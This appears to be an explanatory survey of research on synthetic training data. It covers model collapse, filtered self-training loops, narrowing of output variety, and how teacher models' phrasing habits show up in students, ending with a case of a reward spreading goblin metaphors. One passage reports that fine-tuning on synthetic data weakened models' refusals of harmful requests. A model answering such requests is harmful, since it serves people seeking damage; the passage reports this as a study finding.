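Rejecting outliers reduces the random error in the next model but pulls it toward the checker's opinion. One round helps if the first effect is larger than the second. Over many rounds, the pull wins. Yi and colleagues prove that, for some factor $\rho$ below 1,

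$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{sampling noise},$$

and the noise term vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model therefore converges on $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c$ is right.

Suppose refunds take 10 days, the checker's estimate is 12, and the model's first estimate is 5. If each round halves the gap between the two estimates, the model's estimate goes to 8.5, then 10.25, 11.1 and 11.6. Its error drops from 5 days to a quarter of a day in two rounds, then climbs back toward 2 days. A developer who stopped measuring after the second round would think the loop was working well.

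The experiments partly follow this pattern. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% of images that a checker rated most realistic. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without the checker, quality fell badly, and with weak checkers it either stopped improving early or declined. But the best checker had been trained on the 60,000 real digits, so the process used far more real data than the original 500 images. That checker also rejected too many of the digits that were hard for the model to generate, which can remove rare cases from the training data.

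Their language experiment fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, to summarize news. In each round, the model summarized the training articles, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then leveled off. Without this check, scores hovered around the starting point, so checking wasn't needed to prevent collapse in this loop. The check also required a human-written summary of every article, and a developer who has those could train on them instead.

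Checkers don't have to be perfect to help. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic examples generated by another transformer. Without checking, a student trained on 10 million examples did worse than its generator, which had trained on a fiftieth as many. The paper rates checkers from 0.5 (choosing at random) to 1 (perfect). With 10 million examples, the student overtook its generator when the checker's rating was about 0.6. However, the experiment covered only one round of training, and arithmetic has right answers. *Spend Wisely* (2025) ran repeated rounds of further training on mathematical reasoning, using a reward model to filter the solutions. When every round used the same amount of data, performance improved and then declined. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier progress, though some of these runs also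 declined after very extensive fine-tuning.

### Using several generators

Different models tend to write differently, so answers from several models might be more varied than answers from one. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions and requests with human-written answers. They had models write new answers to the same prompts. In the single-source datasets, one Llama 3.1 model answered every prompt. In the multi-source datasets, Llama and three models of similar size from other developers each answered some of the prompts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the human, single-source or multi-source answers.

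The generated answers averaged about 240 tokens, compared with 79 for the human ones. They also repeated more wording: on a scale where 100 means no repetition within an answer, people scored 89 and the twelve generators scored between 76 and 86. Length probably explains part of this, since a longer answer has more chances to reuse a phrase. The models' sentences varied in meaning almost as much as people's, with an average distance between sentence embeddings of 0.95 compared with 0.97.

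The next table gives two kinds of perplexity, averaged after removing outliers. The "own answers" columns show how poorly the original, untuned model predicts the tuned model's answers. A low figure means that the original model assigns those answers a high probability. The "human text" columns show how poorly the tuned model predicts unseen human answers, so lower is better. The 70B model's results are for data from generators of about the same size.

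| Fine-tuning data | 8B, own answers | 8B, human text | 70B, own answers | 70B, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 8.33 | 1.20 | 5.94 |
| Single-source | 1.26 | 11.04 | 1.15 | 5.86 |
| Multi-source | 1.38 | 6.88 | 1.26 | 4.42 |
| Human | 2.68 | 4.34 | 2.41 | 3.68 |

Multi-source data moved both models in the same direction as human data, while single-source data made the 8B model worse at predicting human text. For the 8B model, multi-source data improved prediction of human text 36% as much as human data did, but changed the model's own answers only 6% as much.

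This may not be an effect of variety, because in every row of the table marked "single-source", the one source was the student itself. Training a model on its own answers should change them little, and the study never tested a generator from another developer on its own. One comparison suggests that this matters. When the 70B model trained on answers from Llama 8B alone, the perplexity of its own answers rose to 1.27, about the same as with four generators of its own size. However, its perplexity on human text got worse, at 6.88, so the two measures don't agree. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number of sources from that of other differences between the datasets, such as style.

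The results on direct measures of variety are mixed too. Within single answers, the 8B model's wording became more repetitive after single-source training but stayed about as repetitive as before after multi-source training. Across a sample of 100 answers, its wording was slightly less varied with four sources than with one. The 70B model's wording was more varied with four sources on both measures. Variety of meaning didn't change significantly in either model. The study also didn't sample many answers to the same prompt, which is how Karouzos and colleagues found most of the narrowing they reported.

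Varied sources had no consistent effect on safety. Data from four sources preserved refusals better than data from one when the generators were small, but worse when the generators were larger and the requests more manipulative. Fine-tuning on these everyday questions made most of the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Human data weakened refusals considerably but also lowered the quality of the answers. Models tuned on synthetic data kept writing well, which could make their harmful answers more useful. A Llama model scored both harm and quality, and nobody checked a sample of its ratings by hand.

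In the last experiment, which bears on checkers, Schaffelder and Gatt asked the models to compare pairs of news summaries, some by people and some by various models, and gave each pair in both orders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untuned 8B model's preference score was 0.26 higher for its own summaries than for the others. This gap fell to 0.19 after single-source training, 0.16 after multi-source training and roughly zero after training on human answers. But the human-tuned model chose every author's summaries about half the time, as it would if it were guessing. The 70B model kept a strong preference for model-written summaries over human ones, whatever it was trained on. If a developer uses such a model as the checker in a loop, the theory of Yi and colleagues predicts that the loop will move toward model-like text.

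### Evidence of benefit from rewritten text

The best evidence that synthetic data can help at scale comes from rewriting web pages for pre-training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds unaltered web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text on its own gave no speedup. Training only on textbook-style chapters, which a model wrote from keywords and outlines, gave notably worse results than training on web text, and a mixture that was two-thirds textbooks also did worse. Rephrased text may be safer because its range of subjects comes from the web rather than from the generator.

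*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports larger gains on benchmarks. The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal parts original and rewritten text, and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Models trained on the best existing web dataset scored 13.8, while those trained on a mix of good web text and pages rewritten as tables with a question and answer scored 17.2. Mixing helped with most formats. Models trained on tutorials scored 12.3 without web text and 14.3 with it, while those trained on mathematics problems scored about the same either way. The models trained on rewritten text did worse on two tests of everyday common sense, which models seem to learn from the original pages.

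The two studies used different measures and reached different conclusions about the best proportion. Kang and colleagues favor about 30% rephrased text, while the benchmark scores peaked at 60% to 80%. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts mostly human text, so training on more human text helps. The benchmark is made of questions, so training on text that looks like questions helps there.

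Varied output also seems to matter more than tidy output. When asked to turn pages into mathematics problems, Qwen 3 included a problem and a solution in all 1,000 sampled outputs, while SmolLM2 completed the solution in only 68%. Yet across the four rewriting formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.6 and those trained on Qwen 3's averaged 14.5. The researchers credit the variety of SmolLM2's text, since over three-quarters of Qwen 3's problems opened in exactly the same way. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

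### What carries over to fine-tuning

Almost all the evidence for accumulation and rewriting concerns pre-training, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly limit their forecast to it. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens, many of them from human-written text that developers already have. A fine-tuning dataset may contain a few thousand examples and no human-written answers.

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested both ways of mixing in fine-tuning. It used three models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, on answering questions about long texts and finishing short stories. With the dataset size fixed, replacing just 10% of the human examples with generated ones raised the loss on human test data. When the researchers instead kept about 2,200 human examples and added generated ones, question answering improved, although the 1-billion-parameter model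 got worse again once generated data reached about 80% of the total. So adding generated examples worked better than replacing human ones here too.

Adding generated stories made the models worse, even though it made the data more varied. The generated stories differed from the human ones in length and content, and by the team's measure the gap between generated and human data was hundreds of times larger for stories than for question answering. Variety helps only if it covers the cases the model will be used for. When Zhu and colleagues trained on generated data alone, more varied datasets usually gave lower loss, but none matched human data.

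*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a similar link between variety and performance. Its experiment used several sets of synthetic mathematics problems, each made from a different share of the problems in GSM8K, from 0.1% to 10%, to fine-tune separate copies of a small Llama model. The models trained on more diverse sets tended to do better. But a set made from more seed problems also contains more human-written material, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from variety itself.

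An average can also hide damage in fine-tuning. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic data and used a statistical method from education research to estimate which skills the model had mastered. It improved at several skills it already had, such as problems about money, and got worse at some weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. Without guidance, a model mostly writes questions of the kind it can already answer.

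To remedy this, they generate questions about the weak skills and keep those on which the model's own answers disagree moderately. On four reasoning benchmarks, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 71.1 to 72.9. Human data raised it to 71.9, and the Self-Instruct method raised it to 71.5. The gains are small, and a stronger outside model checked the answers for every synthetic method. Still, synthetic data did better than human data in fine-tuning here, because the team first found out what the model was bad at.

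A company that fine-tunes once, on answers from a fixed teacher, faces less danger of runaway collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model learned only from stable sources. But stable data can still be wrong or incomplete. Even the "real" stories in the TinyStories experiments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so accumulating data there preserved the writing of two earlier models.

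The broadband company would be in the same position if it kept its 20,000 generated dialogues in the training data for every later version of its assistant. If none of them mentions a router that fails in the rain, keeping them all won't add that case. Checking won't add it either, because a checker can only reject dialogues that already exist, and three more generators won't help much if they all work from the same list of 40 problems. The company would have to get the case from another source, most obviously its customers' own conversations.

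## Whether the narrowing comes from the data or was already in the base model

If narrowing comes from the fine-tuning data, developers can reduce it by choosing better data, such as human-written examples or output from a wider mix of generators. Those changes won't help much if the base model already favors a few answers and fine-tuning only brings them out. Experiments published in 2026 support parts of both explanations. Some of the disagreement is about measurement, because a similarity score can make ordinary answers to the same question look like copies.

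### A preference that the training data never taught

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) make the most direct case that the narrowing was already in the base model, in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* They first looked for the training stage at which answers become alike, by sampling 50 answers from two open model families to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time". The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request after each stage.

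| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers are already very similar after SFT and that later stages increase the similarity only modestly. That describes OLMo better than Tülu, where DPO added about 0.09. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which don't reliably follow instructions, so it can't show whether SFT created the similarity or the base models already had it.

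To find out, the team fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset with no requests for metaphors, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]" to teach the format. None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images under study. The team then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. The most common image was a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language, while the images for hope were more varied. Averaged over the five topics, the most common image appeared in 39% of answers. No fine-tuning example linked time with rivers, so pre-training is the likely source.

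Next, they added one metaphor for each topic to the training data, using the same request as in the test. When the metaphor used the image that the model already preferred, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. Examples with the sixth most common image had little effect, and that image reached only 1% to 12% of answers. The model didn't adopt implausible food images at all, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but training all the parameters gave the same result. They also tested repeated copies of the example for time. One copy was enough to make the model describe time as a river more often, but it adopted the sandwich only after about five to seven copies.

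Fortier and colleagues call SFT data a catalyst rather than a cause because, on their account, the fine-tuning examples bring out and strengthen preferences that the model already has.

The narrowing can also appear without further training. When base models were given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", their images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama's metaphor was a river 87% of the time, and the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 produced a thief 85% and 76% of the time. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports a similar effect using the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model is effectively choosing among. Alignment training typically cuts this number by a factor of two to five, and a short opening in an assistant's style quickly lowers it in a base model too.

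### What the metaphor experiment can't show

The sandwich result weakens the claim that SFT data can't introduce a new preference. Seven copies make up about 0.7% of a training set of fewer than 1,000 examples. Patterns in generated datasets repeat much more often. In the broadband company's dialogues, for instance, the agent opens a third of the conversations with the same sentence. The experiment shows that the effect of one odd example usually fades, but a generator's patterns appear in the data hundreds or thousands of times.

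The food metaphors may also have had an effect that wouldn't show up in a count of sandwich metaphors. When the team trained all the parameters, the share of nostalgia metaphors that used a photograph fell from 79% to 32% with the five food examples added, and the share of time metaphors that used a river fell from 57% to 39%. The model didn't copy the food, but it used its usual images less often. This may be chance variation between training runs, or a few unusual examples may have led the model to use a wider range of images.

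Pre-training didn't determine which image would be most common, either. With the assistant-style opening, the Llama base model most often used a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and light for hope. After fine-tuning, the most common images were a photograph, a map and a compass, respectively. The base model's answers can also be narrow or varied depending on the text that comes before them. After three well-known metaphors on other topics, it compared time to a river in 82% of answers. After three less conventional ones, the river's share was 27%, and 26 images other than the river and the thief made up 71%.

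The study covered only five topics and one 8-billion-parameter model, which is a small basis for a claim about fine-tuning in general. One-sentence metaphors may behave differently from long answers, opinions or support conversations, and commercial SFT datasets are thousands of times larger than LIMA. The study didn't compare human-written with generated examples, and its added metaphors came from Claude. It didn't establish why pre-training leads a model to favor certain images, though in a preliminary check, an image's frequency in the pre-training text didn't predict whether the model favored it.

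A base model's preference may itself come from synthetic data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other base models because its pre-training data included more assistant-like text. If so, pre-training could already have given the student a preference for a metaphor that an older chatbot used often.

### How similar is too similar?

The 100 requests came from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot logs and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, sampling 50 answers to each request. A model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the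 cause, but they list pre-training data, alignment and contamination among the possibilities.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the score that varied answers would get. A null distribution is the range of scores to expect if the suspected effect is absent. Suppose a support assistant answers "Why is my internet slow?" ten times, which gives 45 pairs of answers, and 60% of the pairs score above 0.8. Pairs of answers to unrelated questions almost never score that high, so the assistant seems to be repeating itself constantly. But all ten answers mention the internet, speed and the router. Two answers that blame different faults will therefore look fairly similar. If 25% of pairs with different explanations exceed 0.8, and 85% of pairs with the same explanation do, then the share $w$ of pairs that really repeat an explanation satisfies

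$$0.85w+0.25(1-w)=0.60,\qquad w\approx 0.58.$$

People also repeat explanations. If two human agents gave the same one 40% of the time, $0.85\times0.4+0.25\times0.6=49\%$ of their pairs would exceed the threshold, and the assistant's 60% would be only 11 points above the human level.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made the first of these corrections in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models. Answers to different requests had a median similarity of about 0.11. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering method did. Similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20% of these pairs with the language model and 32% with the clustering method.

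Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded the threshold, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so an effect remains after the correction. The correction may be too strong, because the different-idea pairs also come from models, and a style that the models share could raise those pairs' similarity and hide some real sameness. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated pairs are "only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline".

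The same correction affects the SFT results, because Fortier and colleagues used the same embedding model and requests from the same collection. Tülu 3 8B's average of 0.71 after SFT is close to the level for answers with different ideas, while OLMo's 0.79 and 0.81 are clearly above it. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an average for a single model and the other is a median over many, but it suggests that much of Tülu's narrowing came from preference training.

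Counting ideas avoids the problem with similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters of metaphors for time, a river and a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the images, it found a river in 90% of the original answers they examined and weaving in 3%. It found a river in 81% of new answers from 15 commercial models. The answers were heavily concentrated on one image rather than split into two main clusters. Time is a favorable example for the hivemind claim, though, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

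A river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that uses it constantly may reflect its human sources. Neither study has a human baseline to check this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect crowdworkers' answers to three requests, but discarded the answers because they suspected language models had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models' answers with human answers to the same prompts. Answers from a single model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers by different people. Only about three people answered each prompt, and one model answering repeatedly should be more consistent than several people. But answers from most pairs of different models were also more alike than the human answers. Basque was the only language in which the human answers were more alike than the models'.

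Other comparisons also found less variety in models than in people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a test that asked for colors associated with words. No model matched the variety of the human population, and aligned models were generally at least as uniform as their unaligned versions. Models' answers probably are more alike than people's, but how much more is uncertain.

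### Fine-tuning that makes outputs more varied

If SFT could only reveal or amplify existing preferences, more SFT should not bring a narrow model back to the human range. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For people's answers $p$ and the model's answers $q$, the collision ratio is

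$$R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)},\qquad C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2.$$

If people split evenly between yes and no, their collision probability is 0.5. A model that answers yes 90% of the time has a collision probability of $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, so $R=0.82/0.5=1.64$. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's.

The team fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. They then fine-tuned the same models on Python programs written by people, comparing programs by structure rather than by exact match. Two models began with less variety than the human programs and two with more, and all four moved toward the human level.

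Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can differ from that of its target:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The KL divergence on the right is the model's expected loss on the target answers minus the lowest loss any model could reach. As this gap closes, the model's variety has to approach the target's, even when the target is a generator with a narrow range. The bound is loose, however, since an excess loss of only 0.09 still allows the collision probabilities to differ by 0.3.

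Small datasets can make the mismatch worse. One model started near the human level on the surveys, but its ratio rose to 2.22 early in training before recovering. Surveys are also an easy case, because they offer fixed options and many people answer each question. Jiang and colleagues note that alignment datasets rarely contain several distinct answers to the same request, so a model learns little from them about how widely people's answers vary.

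In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), Fithian, Skobelev and Han also increased variety using only synthetic data. A model wrote five solutions to each programming problem in sequence, each meant to differ from the earlier ones, which were included in the prompt. The researchers then removed the earlier solutions from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on all five, right or wrong. The model therefore drew each solution $y_i$ to problem $x$ from $p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})$, but training raised $p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. As a control, they trained another copy on five solutions per problem that the model had written independently.

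The table shows how often at least one of 100 attempts passed, along with the success rate on a single attempt.

| Benchmark | 100 attempts, before | 100 attempts, after | Change in control | One attempt, before | One attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85.1% | 96.0% | +0.7 points | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| MBPP+ | 74.9% | 87.4% | +1.8 points | 66.5% | 64.8% |
| DS-1000 | 50.7% | 63.2% | −3.4 points | 35.7% | 29.3% |

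The correct programs also differed more in structure, and the gains held on problems left out of training. Both training sets were the same size and came from the same model, so the difference came from how the team collected the solutions, and training on model-written data can't alone explain narrowing. Fithian and colleagues did not repeat the cycle, so they can't say whether the gain would last through several rounds.

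The model could already write the unusual solutions but rarely did so by default. Other work suggests that fine-tuning suppresses variety without removing it. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored the pre-trained weights in selected layers of fine-tuned models. Variety rose substantially in three model families, while quality stayed high. The base model's narrowness alone can't easily explain this. Changing the prompt has a more limited effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoided the obvious, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But more answers became impossible to classify, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

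### How both accounts can be true

The best evidence that the composition of the data matters is a controlled test by Springer and colleagues. They fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on same-sized sets of about 200,000 generated stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more topics wrote stories on a wider variety of topics. This evidence is cleaner than Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3's lines of training, because only the data differed between Springer and colleagues' models.

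These results are compatible with the metaphor experiment because the experiments tested opposite situations. Fortier and colleagues tested topics with no fine-tuning examples or only one, and the model wrote what it tends to write as an assistant. Springer and colleagues and Skobelev and colleagues tested tasks with thousands of examples, and the model followed the examples. The base model seems to set the starting odds of each answer, and the data change those odds depending on the number of relevant examples, so an answer the model already favors needs very few examples.

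Base models also write varied text in many settings. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways than their instruction-tuned versions did, for every pair tested. So the narrow, assistant-like way of writing is already in the base model alongside much broader ones, and fine-tuning makes the narrow one the default.

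Synthetic data may be especially likely to strengthen preferences the student model already has. If the generator and the student learned from similar text, their most frequent answers probably overlap. A generator that compares time to a river in 80% of its metaphors keeps supplying the kind of example that had the largest effect on Llama. Human writers also make this comparison, but nobody has reliably measured how often they would do so in the same task.

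### An experiment that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would start with one base model, ideally one whose pre-training text predates widely used chatbots. People and a generator would each write many answers to the same few hundred open-ended requests. The researchers would then build two training sets from each source, one covering many ideas and one covering only a few, and match the spread of ideas between the human and generated versions of each.

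All four sets would need the same number of answers, of equal length and quality. Length is a serious problem because the generated answers that Schaffelder and Gatt used were about three times as long as the human ones. Quality filters can remove unusual answers, so the team would have to filter first and match the spread of ideas afterward.

Each possible cause predicts a different pattern in the four fine-tuned models:

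| Training answers | Base model's preferences decide | Variety of the data decides | Authorship decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, many ideas | Narrow | Varied | Varied |
| Human, few ideas | Narrow | Narrow | Varied |
| Generated, many ideas | Narrow | Varied | Narrow |
| Generated, few ideas | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |

The researchers would train several copies on each set and test them on new requests, some on subjects that the training answers covered and some on unrelated subjects. They would also collect new human answers to the test requests, supervising the writers so that nobody could use a chatbot. With 50 people per request, an idea that one person in 20 would offer has a 92% chance of appearing at least once. Human raters would then sort all the answers by idea without knowing who or what had written them.

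Existing results suggest that the variety of the training data would determine how varied the model's output is on subjects the data covers, and that the base model's preferences would matter more on other subjects. It would be more surprising if the model trained on varied generated answers still wrote less varied text than the one trained on equally varied human answers. That would mean generated text narrows a student's output through something other than the range of ideas in the text, such as its phrasing or format.

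## How a generator's phrases, formats and templates reappear in the trained model

Generated text has habits, such as stock openings, recurring sentence patterns, headings and a usual length. On one view, the main effect of synthetic data is that the student model inherits these habits from its generator. Unlike the narrowing view, this implies that students of different generators should differ from one another in recognizable ways, and that a student can pick up a new habit without becoming less varied overall. The two effects overlap, though, since a model that opens every answer with the same sentence is both recognizable and repetitive.

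### Why training copies habits

Anything that helps predict the next token lowers the SFT loss, whether or not it has anything to do with the task. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the training dialogues open with a stock phrase, and the model gives that phrase a probability of $p$. The average loss on this choice is

$$L(p)=-f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=f$. Training therefore pushes the model to use the phrase as often as the generator did.

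In the broadband company's data, a third of the conversations open with "I completely understand your frustration". If the base model would have produced this opening 1% of the time, learning to produce it a third of the time cuts the average loss from 1.54 to 0.64. By comparison, if one conversation in 100 includes a useful fact, such as how long a refund takes, and training raises the probability of the right number from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss falls by 2.2 on that conversation, or 0.02 averaged over all of them. Learning the stock phrase therefore lowers the average loss about 40 times as much as learning the fact.

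*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests whether student models copy a pattern that serves no task. The researchers watermarked two teacher models by giving each a slight preference for certain tokens, a pattern that software can detect. They then trained students on the teachers' text. The detector flagged 79% and 81% of the students' own texts, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of the same teachers without the watermark.

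### Tracing students to their teachers

If student models inherit their teachers' habits, it should be possible to identify the teacher from a student's text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on text from five candidate teachers for summarizing, answering questions and following instructions. Overall similarity between a student's text and each teacher's was barely better than guessing at identifying the teacher, scoring about 0.52 where guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was also unreliable. Gemma, one of the teachers, even assigned higher perplexity to its own student's summaries than to those of other students.

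Sentence structure worked better for identifying the teacher. The paper replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "Let me check the router" becomes verb, pronoun, verb, determiner, noun. A simple classifier then used the 50 most common four-tag patterns to predict which teacher was used. In the paper's results table, its accuracy ranges from 51% to 71% over seven datasets, where guessing would give 20%. The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for some datasets, all of them also well above chance. A classifier trained on word sequences was nearly as accurate, at 44% to 68%, and did slightly better on the Alpaca data. The words therefore contain evidence of the teacher, but a raw similarity score probably obscures it by also counting words that belong to the topic.

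Later methods are much more accurate. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student $S$ with an earlier version of the same model, $R$. For text $y_k$ from candidate teacher $k$, the score is

$$s_k=\ell_R(y_k)-\ell_S(y_k),$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per token. Suppose the earlier version has a loss of 1.20 on teacher A's text and 0.80 on teacher B's, and the student has losses of 0.90 and 0.70. The student predicts B's text better, but only because B's text is easy to predict. Its improvement is 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, so A is the likelier teacher.

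Rawat and colleagues distilled three teachers into four small models and kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics. Their method identified the right teacher from four candidates for every student, while choosing by the student's loss alone was right for only two. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from it. When the researchers tracked one small student through training, 32 examples were enough to identify each of three teachers. But the method failed on all the public models when it used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without the reasoning, so for students of reasoning models, most of the recognizable material seems to be in the reasoning.

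Developers usually train a model further after distillation, which might erase what it inherited. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested this on 12 public models built from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the 12 had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training with no new text from R1. The method needs only the models' answers and compares their part-of-speech patterns, after correcting for how close each candidate is to the other candidates in general. It traced all 12 models to R1 on each of four sets of prompts, and it correctly found no such link for the two base models from before distillation. The method of Rawat and colleagues also traced all 12 with mathematical prompts, but it traced none with one set of everyday prompts and only four with another.

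Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, give some evidence that similar base models don't explain why a student resembles its teacher. They adapted a language model separately to text from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, then checked which adapted version best predicted a new text. All six public students with known teachers matched their teacher's family, on 63% to 94% of their texts. Two students trained on GPT output both matched GPT, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

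In the same test, Kimi-K2.6 resembled Claude in 85% of its texts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro resembled GPT in 91%. Nobody has publicly established that these models learned from Claude or GPT, and resemblance alone doesn't prove it, because chatbot text is also common on the web.

These results show that habits pass from teacher to student. They are weaker evidence that inheritance is the *main* effect, because an attribution method can add up differences across hundreds of answers, even when each is too small for a reader to notice. Students also still differ from their teachers. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers to tell three distilled students from their own teachers. The classifiers were right 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

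### Markers that anyone can see

Some inherited habits can be found without statistics. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the teachers that Rawat and colleagues used, puts headings of the form "## Step N" in its solutions to math problems. The headings appeared in all 200 answers that the team checked, about seven per answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers, and QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%.

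Prompting the teacher differently can suppress such markers. Toshniwal and colleagues designed a prompt format that substantially changes Llama's style. When Rawat and colleagues used it to generate the training data, their method identified Llama as the teacher of only two of four students. The count rose to three when they showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers before it wrote its own. So part of what a student inherits depends on how the teacher was prompted, and the people who write the seed prompt have some control over it.

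Deleting the formatting symbols has less effect. When Jang and colleagues removed headings and mathematical markup from the teachers' answers, Llama's ten most distinctive part-of-speech patterns all changed, but the answers still contained phrases such as "Step 1: Define". Qwen-3-8B's ten most distinctive patterns were mostly variants of "let me try", and nine of the ten remained.

### OpenAI's goblins

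In the best-documented case of a habit spreading through a commercial model, OpenAI's models began filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked for it to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find these increases especially alarming at the time.

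With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. This time, OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

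The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without them. Reinforcement learning changes the weights that the model uses for every conversation, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in others.

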